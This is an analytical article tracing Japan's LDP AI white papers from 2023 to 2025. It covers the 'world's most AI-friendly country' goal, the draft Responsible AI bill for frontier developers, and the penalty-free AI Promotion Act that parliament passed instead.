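# Japan as "the world's most AI-friendly country": the LDP's AI white papers and the views of Akihisa Shiozaki and Takuya Hirai

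## The party team and its first AI white paper, 2023

Every spring since 2023, a group of lawmakers in Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the country's main ruling party throughout these years, has published a white paper on artificial intelligence. These papers are non-binding party proposals to the government, unlike white papers in many countries, which are government documents. They have still shaped policy. The government adopted the group's best-known goal of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country", and in 2025 parliament passed a national AI law, the AI Promotion Act, after the party had pressed for legislation.

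Masaaki Taira chaired the team that wrote the first paper. Akihisa Shiozaki and Takuya Hirai worked with him and became two of the most active public advocates of the paper's ideas. They base much of their case on Japan's weaknesses: its workforce is shrinking, its companies are slow to take up AI, and the leading AI models come from abroad.

### How a party proposal reaches the prime minister

The LDP set up its Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team worked under the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society (the digital headquarters). The title page of the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023) shows that the headquarters is part of the Policy Research Council, which settles party policy. Taira chaired the project team and Hirai headed the digital headquarters, according to a machine-translated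 party news item in nishio's online notes.

Shiozaki was the project team's secretary general. WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki* (2023), a conference biography, says he had earlier worked as a lawyer, steering companies through regulatory investigations, and spent a year from 2006 as a senior policy adviser in the Prime Minister's office. Nakamura (2023), who organised an event at which Hirai spoke, recalls that Hirai had been Japan's first digital minister. In that post, Hirai ran the ministry responsible for digitising the state.

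In its profile *Akihisa Shiozaki*, the McCain Institute, an American policy institute, calls Shiozaki the "lead author" of the 2023 paper, which probably means he was the politician with the most responsibility for a joint text. The team thanked an outside working group of one McKinsey consultant and four lawyers for extensive help with the drafting. *AI White Paper* (Sanbe, 2023), an announcement from one member's law firm, also says the draft included the working group's recommendations.

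In April 2026, Taira told an audience of investors and founders how party proposals become government policy. Lawmakers introduce ideas in February and March and finish their papers by late April, before the Golden Week holidays. The LDP folds those papers into its own growth strategy around the end of May. Two or three weeks later, the government issues a growth strategy or basic policy that incorporates the party's version. "When I create a PT [project team], it almost becomes national policy," Taira said, according to PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026).

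This was a politician advertising his own influence, but with solid reason. An LDP-led cabinet normally clears its bills with the party's policy bodies before sending them to parliament. A proposal that the Policy Research Council has already approved therefore comes with much of the political support that a ministry would otherwise have to find. Ministers also formally receive such proposals. For example, the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on “Digital Nippon 2026” from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026) records that the digital minister met the digital headquarters in May 2026 to accept that year's general digital programme.

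The project team had a full draft by 30 March 2023. After the Policy Research Council approved it, Taira announced online that the AI paper and a companion paper on blockchain services were now LDP policy. The team handed both to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May. Two days later Kishida attended the first meeting of the government's new AI Strategy Council. Three of its members had already helped the party team. The AI researchers Yutaka Matsuo and Hiroaki Kitano had been expert witnesses, and the lawyer Jun Okada had been in the working group.

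The handover to Kishida was partly ceremonial, though. The government had already arranged a first meeting of ministries on 24 April, called the AI Strategy Team, as The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread* reported at the time. The party's draft had been public for more than three weeks by then, so it may well have prompted the officials, but they might have responded to ChatGPT anyway.

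### The evidence that Japan lagged

The March draft, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), focused on foundation models, which are large AI models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Companies that build the most capable foundation models are called frontier developers, and in early 2023 the leading ones were foreign. Because the performance of these models depends heavily on computing power and data, the team expected those who already had money, data and skilled people to pull further ahead.

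The team had several figures showing that Japan was behind other countries. The Swiss business school IMD had ranked it 29th of 63 economies for digital competitiveness in September 2022, and last on measures including the use of data. In a survey by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, about 21% of Japanese companies had introduced AI, compared with 44% in the United States. At CVPR, a leading AI conference, Chinese authors accounted for 45% of papers, American authors for 21% and Japanese authors for 1.5%. The United States planned to put $2.6 billion into shared computing and data for AI, and Britain £900 million into computing.

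Little of this bears directly on generative AI. The IMD ranking predates ChatGPT and covers digital competitiveness as a whole, and a second comparison of business adoption uses a consultancy's 2018 survey. CVPR is a conference on computer vision, a field in which the team credited Japanese companies with competitive products such as face recognition. The numbers support a general claim that Japan was behind in research and slow to adopt AI, but they cannot show whether it would also be slow to adopt the new tools. One member of the government's council thought Japan was taking them up quickly, citing ChatGPT's very favourable reception there and the speed at which people were finding uses for it.

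The government had published an AI strategy in 2019 and updated it each year through 2022, but it had no plan for a 2023 edition and intended to give AI one chapter in a broader innovation strategy. The project team's first recommendation was therefore a new national strategy and a single "command tower" to run AI policy across the ministries.

The phrase "AI-friendly" does not appear in the Japanese draft or the English slides (Liberal Democratic Party, *The AI White Paper*, 2023). The nearest expression is "AI-ready society", which the team quoted from the government's 2019 strategy. "The most AI-friendly country in the world" first appears in the subtitle of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024). The Liberal Democratic Party (2026) has since written that it pursued national strategy under the "AI-friendly" banner from the first paper onwards, which slightly simplifies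 the history.

### What the team proposed

The team cited research finding that foundation models improve sharply once their training uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Very few organisations could supply that much computing power. A single training run could take months, and a good model needs several runs. The team wanted the state to treat computing as infrastructure and to expand domestic capacity that companies and public bodies could share, like the AI cloud a national research institute already ran. It also asked for more support for designing high-performance chips.

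Data was the other shortage. Because Japan has universal health insurance, it has collected high-quality medical records for decades, but different systems store them in different formats, which makes them hard to link. Foreign models had also learned too little about Japan. The English slides illustrate this with a picture that a foreign image generator produced when asked for Japanese shrines. The team recommended that public bodies archive their data in a form that foundation models can use, and that the government lead the building of a large collection of Japanese text. It also wanted Japan to supply suitable Japanese data to both foreign and domestic models. If Japanese people and companies were going to use American models anyway, the country had an interest in making those models better at Japanese.

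The team wanted the government to be an early customer for AI, with pilot projects starting at once in work such as drafting ministers' answers to parliament, taking minutes, checking application forms for errors and answering questions from the public. A specialist unit inside government would collect examples and help other offices copy them. For cities, the team wanted looser conditions on the special zones where the state relaxes regulations. Applicants to the existing scheme had to cover roughly five fields of city life, but a useful AI project might cover only one or two.

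Worker shortages come up in this part of the paper. The team reasoned that a country with a falling population and strained public finances has to use AI to cut waste and make human work as efficient as possible. The argument is brief and concerns public administration. The AI Strategy Council's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理*, which followed in May, extended it to the whole country, listing the rapid fall in the working population among the reasons why generative AI suited Japan, along with a positive popular image of robots.

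The team said small and medium-sized firms lacked the money and staff to adopt AI. It proposed modest measures to help them move their IT systems to the cloud, which it saw as a precondition for any gain in productivity, and to support retraining. It wanted larger firms to appoint a chief digital officer. The team accepted that AI would speed up work in some occupations and push some people to change jobs, and it asked for an urgent study of the effects on industry. It may have gone no further because its seven hearings included officials, academics, lawyers and technology companies but no trade unions.

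### No second battleship *Yamato*

Most of the experts the team consulted agreed that Japan could not easily develop a competitive foundation model in the short term from domestic resources alone. The team concluded that companies and researchers should start building on foreign models straight away and learn by doing so. It also concluded that the state should keep funding basic research at home, so that Japan would retain people who understood how to make such models.

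Shiozaki put it more sharply that summer in a talk about policy on a "Japanese ChatGPT". He spoke at the New Context Conference, held online on 8 June according to Digital Garage's *Gen AIが創造する新しいグローバルコミュニティ* (2023). CNET Japan's headline for the talk, in the machine translation that nishio keeps, was "We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore".

The *Yamato* and its sister ship were the largest battleships any navy ever built. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, just as aircraft carriers were making battleships obsolete, and American aircraft sank it in 1945. In Japan the name still suggests a huge prestige project that is out of date by the time it is finished. Read together with the white paper, the remark meant that Japan should not stake its money on one giant national model built to match the size of OpenAI's.

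Timing was a large part of the problem. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported a similar worry from the government's own discussions that year. Under the normal budget cycle, a ministry requests money for a research project in the summer and the project starts the following year, which was too slow given how quickly language models were changing.

Japan was still developing its own models. Scientific American reported that researchers were using Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer and one of the fastest in the world, to train one. Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* reported that the government's draft promised to strengthen domestic capacity in generative AI. Scientific American also quoted Passaglia, a University of Tokyo physicist, who found Japanese models "far behind GPT-4" but saw no technical barrier to catching up, "just a question of resources".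 This is the best reply to Shiozaki, because if a lack of resources is what keeps Japan behind the frontier, spreading the resources it has thinly will keep it there. Whether that matters depends on how safely Japan can rely on foreign suppliers, which the 2023 paper discussed only briefly.

### The case for moving towards regulation

Japan had governed AI in general almost entirely by soft law (guidelines and standards that companies follow voluntarily) rather than hard law (binding duties that the state can enforce). CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, lists the main documents: social principles for "human-centric" AI in March 2019, guidelines on the use of AI that August, and further governance guidance from the economy ministry in 2021 and 2022. Any binding rules came from laws for particular sectors, such as medicine and transport.

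The project team thought this position was becoming hard to maintain. It reasoned that more powerful AI brings larger risks, including convincing falsehoods, forged images and voices, cyberattacks and military use. Other governments were already responding with law. The EU was preparing rules that varied with the level of risk, members of both parties in the US Congress were examining bills, and the EU and US were trying to keep their systems compatible. China already had binding rules in force. AI products also cross borders, and the leading foundation models came mainly from Western companies. The team therefore thought that Japan's AI market would probably end up isolated if its rules stayed far from everyone else's, and that the risks of a completely different framework would eventually outweigh the benefits.

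The team therefore recommended that the government examine concrete measures, "including legal regulation", in three areas: serious violations of human rights, such as the exploitation of children or state surveillance of citizens; national security, such as cyberattacks and the leakage of technology; and improper interference in the democratic process, such as deepfakes of politicians and foreign meddling in elections. The team also recommended that Japan use its G7 presidency that year to help write international rules, an effort that became the Hiroshima AI Process.

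This was a cautious call to move towards regulation, which is easy to miss given the later slogan. The team asked for a study but drafted no duties or penalties. It warned that hard law alone could never keep up with such a fast-moving technology, and it suggested only guidelines for copyright. Elsewhere in the paper it wanted to cut rules, above all the old requirements for paper documents and in-person inspection that stop people from using software instead. But for the gravest risks, it told the government that voluntary guidance, which the government had relied on for four years, might no longer be enough.

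The isolation argument works best for exporters. A Japanese company that wants to sell in Europe must meet European rules whatever Tokyo decides, and it will find that easier if its home rules are similar. The argument works less well for imports, since a foreign developer that already meets strict rules elsewhere can sell into a looser market without extra effort. It also relied on a forecast that Europe and the United States would converge on binding law, but by May 2026 the LDP itself was describing the United States as accelerating deregulation.

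The government was selective in adopting the first paper's recommendations. It soon set up the council, and in 2024 the party judged that the recommendations "have largely been realized or are being implemented". The Japanese edition, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), called the first paper the "Big Bang" of AI in Japan. The response to hard law was much less favorable. At the new council's first meeting, a member argued for soft law wherever possible, in step with other countries. *Recommendations on Japan’s AI Strategy in the New Era of AI* (2023), from the software industry's lobby group BSA, praised the project team for encouraging the government to speed up the adoption of AI.

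The council's May 2023 summary of the issues gave more attention to risk than earlier Japanese strategies had, but it still put voluntary efforts by business first, as CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* notes. In June the council told two ministries to merge their existing guidelines and update them for generative AI. The ministries published the result in April 2024. By then a working group of the project team had drafted a binding law.

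## The 2024 white paper: the "most AI-friendly country" and a draft law for frontier developers

Between the first and second white papers, Japan's most visible work on AI rules was diplomatic. At the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the seven governments would agree on what to expect from organisations that build or supply advanced AI systems. Ministers settled a framework that December, and the G7 leaders approved it on the 6th, according to the AI Strategy Council's review of the year. It includes guiding principles and a code of conduct. In May 2024 Kishida announced a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions that support the process, as Japan Up Close reported in *What Potential New Regulations Mean for Japan's AI Strategy* (2024).

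Each country can enforce the principles and code by law or let companies follow them voluntarily. Japan could therefore lead the negotiations without deciding whether it needed binding rules at home, a question the project team had raised in 2023.

The project team also called for a new institution in an emergency recommendation to the government in December 2023. In February 2024 the government opened the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates AI systems and has no regulatory powers. AISI is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025). The Liberal Democratic Party counted it as the third such institute in the world, after those of Britain and the United States, and the first in Asia. The party credits its own recommendation, but officials also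 had foreign examples to follow, because Britain and the United States had announced their institutes a month before the recommendation.

The team worried that the new institute might lack people and money, and asked the government for both. The team also wanted AISI to work out methods for testing AI, recruit specialists in national security and cybersecurity, and study whether outside auditors should certify AI systems.

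Between April 2023 and March 2024 the team held 33 meetings and exchanged views with more than 80 experts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke first, about uses of ChatGPT. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, described his company's strategy in December. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who has warned that humans could lose control of it, spoke about government policy in March. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also appeared, along with Japanese banks, insurers and city governments. The list again includes no trade union, and no artists' or writers' organisation, although the paper has a section on copyright.

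### What "AI-friendly" meant

The Liberal Democratic Party's English summary of the second paper, dated 11 April 2024, defines the most AI-friendly country as the one "with the best understanding of AI and the easiest AI R&D and implementation". The Japanese phrase translated as "understanding", *rikai ga aru*, can mean being well disposed towards something as well as knowing about it.

The team attached no ranking, target figure or date to the goal, which makes it hard to judge whether Japan has reached it. The definition also doesn't cover how many rules such a country should have. The government later adopted the phrase as the "basic concept" of the Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan* (2026). Some observers had already attributed the party's work to the government. The Diplomat's *Can Japan Become the 'World's Most AI-friendly Country'?* (2024), for example, called the party's document "the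 government's second AI White Paper".

A diagram in the paper shows how the team expected Japan to become more competitive. As more people use AI, they generate more data and attract more investment. The data and money strengthen research, and researchers produce more convenient tools, which bring in more users. Better computing infrastructure supports the cycle.

This should work well for a country whose own companies supply the tools. But if a Japanese firm subscribes to an American chatbot, much of its spending goes abroad, and its data helps Japanese researchers only if the firm keeps that data and agrees to share it. The team saw part of this problem, warning that without its own research capacity, Japan would miss the chance to enter the growing business of supplying AI and couldn't examine the inner workings of the systems that created its risks.

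The team included safety in the same cycle. It reasoned that people use and develop AI more readily in an environment they trust, and that research in turn produces better safety technology. On this view, regulation can help innovation. The Cabinet Office took a similar view in a May 2024 draft. It recalled that the AI Strategy Council had described clear rules as a "guardrail" a year earlier, and added that innovation needs suitable guardrails.

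Figures that the Cabinet Office later used to justify the 2025 AI law give this idea some support. Only 13% of people in Japan thought that current rules and laws made AI safe to use, and 9% used generative AI. In China the figures were 74% and 56%. But Germans trusted their rules more than Americans did (39% to 30%) and used generative AI less (35% to 46%). The figures on trust and use come from different surveys, and people may trust AI because they already use it.

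The team's own explanation of why organisations were slow to adopt AI also suggests that safety rules could do only a limited amount to speed up adoption. The team said organisations did not know what AI could do, had no internal arrangements for introducing it, feared risks or breaches of regulation, and found the available services inadequate. Safety rules would mainly ease the fear of risk, and new legal duties might increase the fear of breaking the law.

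### Adoption, electricity and robots

Most of the team's proposals on adoption therefore offered practical help. The team feared that organisations would fall behind as they had with cloud computing, and it wanted the public and private sectors to publish examples of successful use with measured results. Ministries would get new guidelines on using AI with confidential information. Companies would appoint chief AI officers, replace ageing computer systems and clarify which skills their staff needed. To help smaller firms, the team proposed extending an existing IT subsidy to cover AI services.

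The team also wanted the government to explain how existing law applied to AI, especially in medicine, legal services, copyright and personal data. Companies might be avoiding lawful uses because they were unsure of the rules. The team suggested a fast channel for companies' questions and, where necessary, trial environments in which regulators and companies could test how a rule should work.

On infrastructure, the team cited a forecast that demand for servers and storage in Japan would grow by 15.8% a year up to 2030, compared with 12.9% worldwide. It wanted data centres in the country to protect important data, keep response times short and maintain services in an emergency. The state would offer financial support to attract private investment. It would also expand the national AI cloud and start work on a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer that could handle AI as well as simulations.

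Electricity was a harder problem. An appendix lists too few data centres, too little grid capacity and high construction costs among Japan's difficulties. The team asked the government to consider every possible way to secure enough power quickly and cheaply, particularly low-carbon power. It did not estimate how much Japan would need or choose between ways of generating it, leaving those decisions to the government.

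The 2024 white paper gave labour shortages more attention than the 2023 one. The team hoped robots could do some of the work as the population shrank and aged, and it called for much more research on robots with "innovative" AI that could adapt to changing surroundings. It said current AI could not do this, so this part of the labour argument depended on a future breakthrough, while office software could help sooner. The team also listed rising unemployment among the concerns about AI, but it did not explain how a country might lose jobs in some occupations while lacking workers in others.

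### Guidelines first, and law for a few models

The paper's safety chapter opens with a list of risks. AI systems produce false or biased answers, and users can trick them into ignoring their developers' limits. Attackers can corrupt training data, and criminals can use forged voices and videos for fraud. A malfunction in finance, medicine or transport could spread through a whole system. The list ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. The team noted experts' warnings that humans might lose control of it, with destructive results.

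The team concluded from this that rules should be light. As in 2023, it argued that rigid law could not keep up with AI. It therefore wanted companies to assess and reduce risks themselves, following guidelines that officials can revise. The state should add law only where the size of the risk and developments abroad justify it, and should keep that law to the minimum. The team also said the government should check whether existing laws on medicine, finance and self-driving vehicles need changing, and should create a new legal framework for AI models with "extremely high" risks.

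This went further than the government's position in 2021, when the economy ministry considered binding requirements across all AI systems "unnecessary at the moment", according to Japan Up Close. The team's position also became firmer over the course of the paper. In the opening chapter, it wrote that Japan needed to consider a minimum of hard law. In the safety chapter, it called some legal duties on safety and transparency necessary and told the government to create them.

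Speed is a weaker argument for soft law than it appears. The ministries took about ten months to merge and update their voluntary guidelines, so soft law can be slow too. A statute can also set general duties and leave the technical details to standards that change more often, which is how the working group's lawyers had designed their bill.

### The Responsible AI bill

On 16 February 2024, four lawyers and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, presented the draft "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI" (the Responsible AI bill) to the project team. It was an outline in slides, without numbered articles, and its drafters were volunteers.

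The Liberal Democratic Party working group described two dangers if Japan alone had no binding rules. Its main concern in both was that the Japanese government would not know enough to act. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process launches a service in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's design, training data or security. In the other, a large American company voluntarily shares some information in normal times, but when something goes wrong, it deals first with American and European authorities, which have legal powers over it, and Japan gets less information, and gets it later.

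Under the bill, the government would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes. The drafters did not intend to cover small models or start-ups, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), a law firm's account. A designated developer would have to set up arrangements to:

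1. test safety in particularly high-risk areas, with its own staff and with outsiders, for example by "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm;
2. share information about risks with other companies and the government;
3. invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who stole them could use to run it;
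4. have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them;
5. adopt ways of telling users when generative AI is in use;
6. publish what its AI can do and where its limits lie;
7. promote research on the risks AI poses to society.

The working group adapted these duties from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government, leaving out an eighth commitment to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. Many of the companies that Japan would probably have designated had therefore already promised to meet these duties. The bill would also have required them to show Japan that they were doing so.

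The law would state the duties only in general terms. Companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards, such as how often to test a model and how strong its security must be. Japan already used a version of this arrangement, called co-regulation, for large online platforms. It allows standards to change with the technology, but it also lets the regulated companies influence how demanding their duties are. The working group had not decided whether to require codes of conduct negotiated with other interested parties, or whether private bodies should certify compliance.

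Developers would report regularly to the government or to a third party such as AISI. The government would review the reports, publish its assessment and, in some cases, demand corrections. If a developer failed in its duties or an incident occurred, officials could require further information and inspect its premises. They would have no power to approve or block a model before its release.

The slides provide for both financial and criminal penalties but set no amounts, whereas the EU's rules allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The slides are also inconsistent about what would trigger a penalty. A detailed slide lists penalties for breaching the reporting duty or government orders, while the summary slide refers to breaches of duties in general. Under the detailed slide, a developer that tested its model badly but reported this honestly would face a penalty only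 if it then disobeyed an order to improve.

Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* relayed Nikkei's report that the party would seek a law within the year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. In the April white paper, the team asked the government to build on the ideas in the February draft bill but set no deadline. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* describes that draft as one of two publications that "strongly signaled" new legislation, though the government later softened its approach.

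### Which models, and whose?

The team did not define "extremely high risk". It told the government to study developments abroad and then clarify which models the law should cover. The working group had also left this open, but it suggested possible measures such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data and whether a model was general-purpose. Its examples did not include the amount of computing used in training, which was the measure in the 2023 paper.

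Size is also an imperfect guide to danger. A small model that specialises in biology might help someone make a weapon and still fall below the threshold, while a much larger model might do little harm. The white paper's wording and the bill's test therefore covered different groups of models, and the government would have had to choose between them. Companies can check in advance whether a model meets a size threshold, but they could argue with the government for months over whether it is "extremely" risky.

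Foreign developers posed a more serious problem, because they made most of the leading models. The drafters left open whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan. Such a rule could apply to a large American company with Japanese customers and a local office. Officials could demand documents from its staff and fine it, but they would need American cooperation to inspect its laboratories in the United States.

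The bill would do much less about companies from countries outside the Hiroshima AI Process, even though they were one of the drafters' reasons for proposing it. Such a company might have no staff or property in Japan, so it could ignore both the reporting duty and the fine. A model with freely downloadable weights creates a similar difficulty, since a Japanese business could run it without dealing with its developer. The bill would probably have worked best on companies that were already fairly willing to cooperate.

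The team's treatment of AGI is difficult to reconcile with its wider message. Immediately after mentioning a possible loss of control, the team wrote that concern about risk must not make people hesitate to use or develop AI. This is reasonable for ordinary uses, such as a town hall summarising its minutes with a chatbot, which need not wait because of what a far more powerful system might do one day. But that risk could be a good reason for companies trying to build such a system to slow down or stop. The bill would have made these companies test their models and share the results, but neither the bill nor the white paper specified what should happen if the tests showed that a model was too dangerous to release.

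### What Taira, Shiozaki and Hirai said

Taira, who still chaired the project team, told Nikkei Asia that Japan was not considering strict regulation and that "there will be as few regulations as possible", according to CoinGeek. He added that overseas technology companies often asked him about this. His answer is compatible with a "minimum" law, but a foreign executive hearing it could easily have missed that his team was also recommending binding duties for some developers.

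Shiozaki had a smaller formal role by then. The LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024), the digital headquarters' general programme, lists Takuo Komori as secretary general of the AI team, the post Shiozaki had held in 2023, and does not list Shiozaki as an officer of the headquarters or any of its project teams. His *Yamato* remark predates the slogan and the bill, so it is poor evidence of what he thought about either.

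Hirai still led the headquarters and signed the programme's foreword in May 2024. He wrote about a "digital way" suited to Japan, which had fallen to 32nd in the world for digital competitiveness, and did not mention the bill or the "AI-friendly" goal. He argued that because Japan was a lap behind, it could study others' mistakes and avoid widening inequality as it digitised, which he believed the West and China had failed to do. He compared countries that move too fast to runners who tire before the finish, and said that Japan was steadily preparing the ground for generative AI. A month earlier, the AI team had written with far more urgency, warning that competition was intensifying and that little time remained.

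## From party goal to national law and plan, mid-2024 to 2025

In the spring of 2024, Japan looked likely to regulate the largest AI models. The project team asked for a minimum of hard law in April, and in May the government's AI Strategy Team also recommended new rules for large foundation models, according to CSIS. A year later, parliament passed a law that encourages companies to use AI and contains no penalties.

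### How the binding duties disappeared

In July 2024 the government set up an expert committee, the AI Policy Study Group, to examine whether Japan needed AI legislation and what kind. Yutaka Matsuo, who had advised the party team in 2023, chaired it, and the head of AISI was his deputy. The members also included Naoto Ikegai, a law professor who had helped present the stricter Responsible AI bill that February. The group heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta in September, and from Japanese companies, academics and the city of Kobe. It discussed a draft report on 26 December and published the final version on 4 February 2025.

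Officials were already preparing a different kind of bill while the group was working. In November 2024 the Cabinet Office wrote a briefing for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to parliament. 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024) describes a bill devoted to promoting AI. The bill had chapters on principles, basic measures, a national strategy and a headquarters, but none on duties for frontier developers or on penalties.

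The science minister, Minoru Kiuchi, later said that the government had based its bill on the February report (内閣府, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2025). But the bill's basic shape was at least three months older than that report. The binding duties therefore seem to have been dropped between May and November 2024, though these papers do not show who decided this.

The study group gave its reasons in the December draft, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ（案）*. It wrote that penalties make rules more effective but take time to define, are hard to adjust and can hold back the industry they cover. Japanese companies are generally careful to obey the law, and the group feared that new rules would lead them to give up legal research and services. It wanted regulation only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work, with ministries relying first on existing laws for each sector. It also questioned selecting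 models for regulation by size or computing power, because developers were building smaller models that performed very well.

These arguments are stronger against a broad law than against the Responsible AI bill, which would have covered only a few developers, most of them probably foreign. A cautious Japanese manufacturer that added a chatbot to its website would have had no new duties. The doubt about size is a reason to choose the threshold carefully, and the bill's drafters had already suggested other criteria.

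The group's reliance on existing laws also left gaps. It drew up a table of AI risks and the laws that already applied to them, such as copyright law for images that imitate manga characters and criminal law for computer viruses. It wrote "none" for two risks: that people absorbed in conversations with an AI might kill themselves, and that humans might lose control of AGI. The project team had listed loss of control among its concerns when it asked for a legal framework for the riskiest models. The study group recommended considering new legislation later, if risks emerged that existing rules could not handle.

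Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at CSIS who had earlier presented to the project team, cites factors beyond the group's own arguments. Donald Trump had won the US presidency and repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In Europe, an influential report on competitiveness had raised fears that the EU's rules went too far. The LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 general election, which made ambitious laws harder to pass. Habuka also thinks the complexity of AI risks and the difficulty of assessing the safety of advanced models were reasons for caution.

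Some of this appears in the group's draft, especially the uncertainty about which models cause which risks, but the American influence is Habuka's inference. The draft described Biden's order, including its reporting duty for the largest models, as still in effect and did not mention any change in US policy. The timing also weakens the inference. Trump won the election in November, the same month the Cabinet Office wrote its briefing, and took office two months later. Officials may have expected the repeal, since Trump had promised it during the campaign, but they had probably begun work on a promotion bill before the election. The LDP's defeat came only days before November, so it is a weak explanation for the same reason. Both events more likely discouraged the government from returning to binding duties than caused it to drop them.

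### What the AI Promotion Act does

The government submitted the bill on 28 February 2025 and the lower house passed it on 24 April, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Parliament gave it final approval on 28 May. Most of the AI Promotion Act took effect on 4 June, and the rest on 1 September.

The Act's purpose is to improve people's lives and develop the economy, according to Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025). Its principles include keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan, making the country's AI industry more competitive and playing a leading part in international cooperation. They also call for transparency, because misuse can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

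The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters to run the policy. The prime minister chairs it, and every other cabinet minister is a member. It is close to the "command tower" that the project team had requested in 2023. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan for the cabinet to approve and coordinates the ministries.

Three articles matter most to companies:

- Article 7 covers any business that develops AI products, supplies them or uses AI in its work. Such a business should try to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI, and it "must cooperate" with national and local government measures.
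- Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. The government approved them on 19 December 2025.
- Article 16 tells the government to collect information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. It can then give companies guidance and advice, or take "other necessary measures".

The Act sets no penalty for businesses that ignore the words "must cooperate", and CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* treats the duties on private businesses as non-binding. Companies can still be punished under other laws, for example if they misuse personal data. In *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, the Japanese lawyers Inoue and Kamata (2025) place the Act in a national tradition of "regulation by guidance", in which officials prefer persuasion to punishment.

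The government's main means of pressure is publicity. The Act does not mention naming companies, but Clifford Chance's *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025) notes that "necessary measures" is a broad term and that Japanese media expected the government to name those who seriously infringed people's rights. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, also says the government may publish a company's name. Clifford Chance thought the bill's abstract wording left the extent of official power unclear. That gives officials room to act but makes it harder for companies to predict what they will do.

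Early in 2025, members of parliament objected that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek described the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, as Chinese territory. CSIS reports that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor, replied that the government was preparing a law under which it would first issue guidance and then take stronger measures if guidance failed. The Act provides for the guidance but does not specify any stronger measures.

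The AI Promotion Act and the Responsible AI bill differ on almost every point:

| | Responsible AI bill (2024 draft) | AI Promotion Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Designated developers of large foundation models | All businesses that develop, supply or use AI, as well as public bodies, researchers and citizens |
| What companies must do | Arrange safety tests, share information about risks and protect model weights, among other duties | Try to make active use of AI and cooperate with government measures |
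| Detailed standards | Written by companies or industry bodies to meet legal duties | Voluntary government guidelines |
| Reporting | Regular reports to the government or a third party | No regular reports |
| Investigation | Power to demand information and inspect premises | Power to study harmful cases, with companies' cooperation |
| Response to failures | Orders to improve, with financial and criminal penalties | Guidance, advice and possibly publicity |

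The Act gives Japanese officials a clear basis for asking questions after an accident, but a foreign developer can still give them little information in reply, as the bill's drafters had feared. Publicity might persuade a company with many Japanese customers to say more, but it would have little effect on one with no office or reputation in Japan.

Before the bill reached parliament, Habuka had pointed to another problem with voluntary disclosure. If the public criticises companies for what they reveal but ignores those that refuse to answer, it is safer for companies to stay silent. Habuka wanted officials to use the information mainly to learn good practice, and to limit who could see sensitive material. That would encourage companies to talk, but it would make it harder for outsiders to check what the government had learned.

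The study group answered that writing a company's responsibilities into law has some effect, even without regulation. This is plausible for the law-abiding Japanese firms it described, but the group gave no evidence that the same is true of foreign frontier developers. The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and make changes if necessary, so stricter duties remain possible.

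### What the government's figures supported

The government argued that Japan was behind in AI and that its people were worried about the technology. In the government's summary of the bill, Japan ranked 12th for private investment in AI in 2023, with about $0.7 billion. The United States had $67.2 billion, China $7.8 billion and Britain $3.8 billion. The American economy was six to seven times the size of Japan's, but its private AI investment was almost 100 times as large.

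The gap in business use was much smaller. About 47% of Japanese companies used generative AI at work, compared with 85% in the United States, 84% in China and 73% in Germany. Only 9% of individuals in Japan used it, but both figures can be right because a company may count as a user when only a few of its employees have tried a tool. The figures suggest many Japanese firms had started using AI before it became a habit for most people.

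The investment figures are a good reason for the Act's provisions on shared computing, data and training, but weaker evidence for light regulation. Japan had relied mainly on voluntary guidelines and still attracted little investment, while China had binding AI rules and attracted far more. Market size, available capital and the number of skilled researchers could all matter more than AI law.

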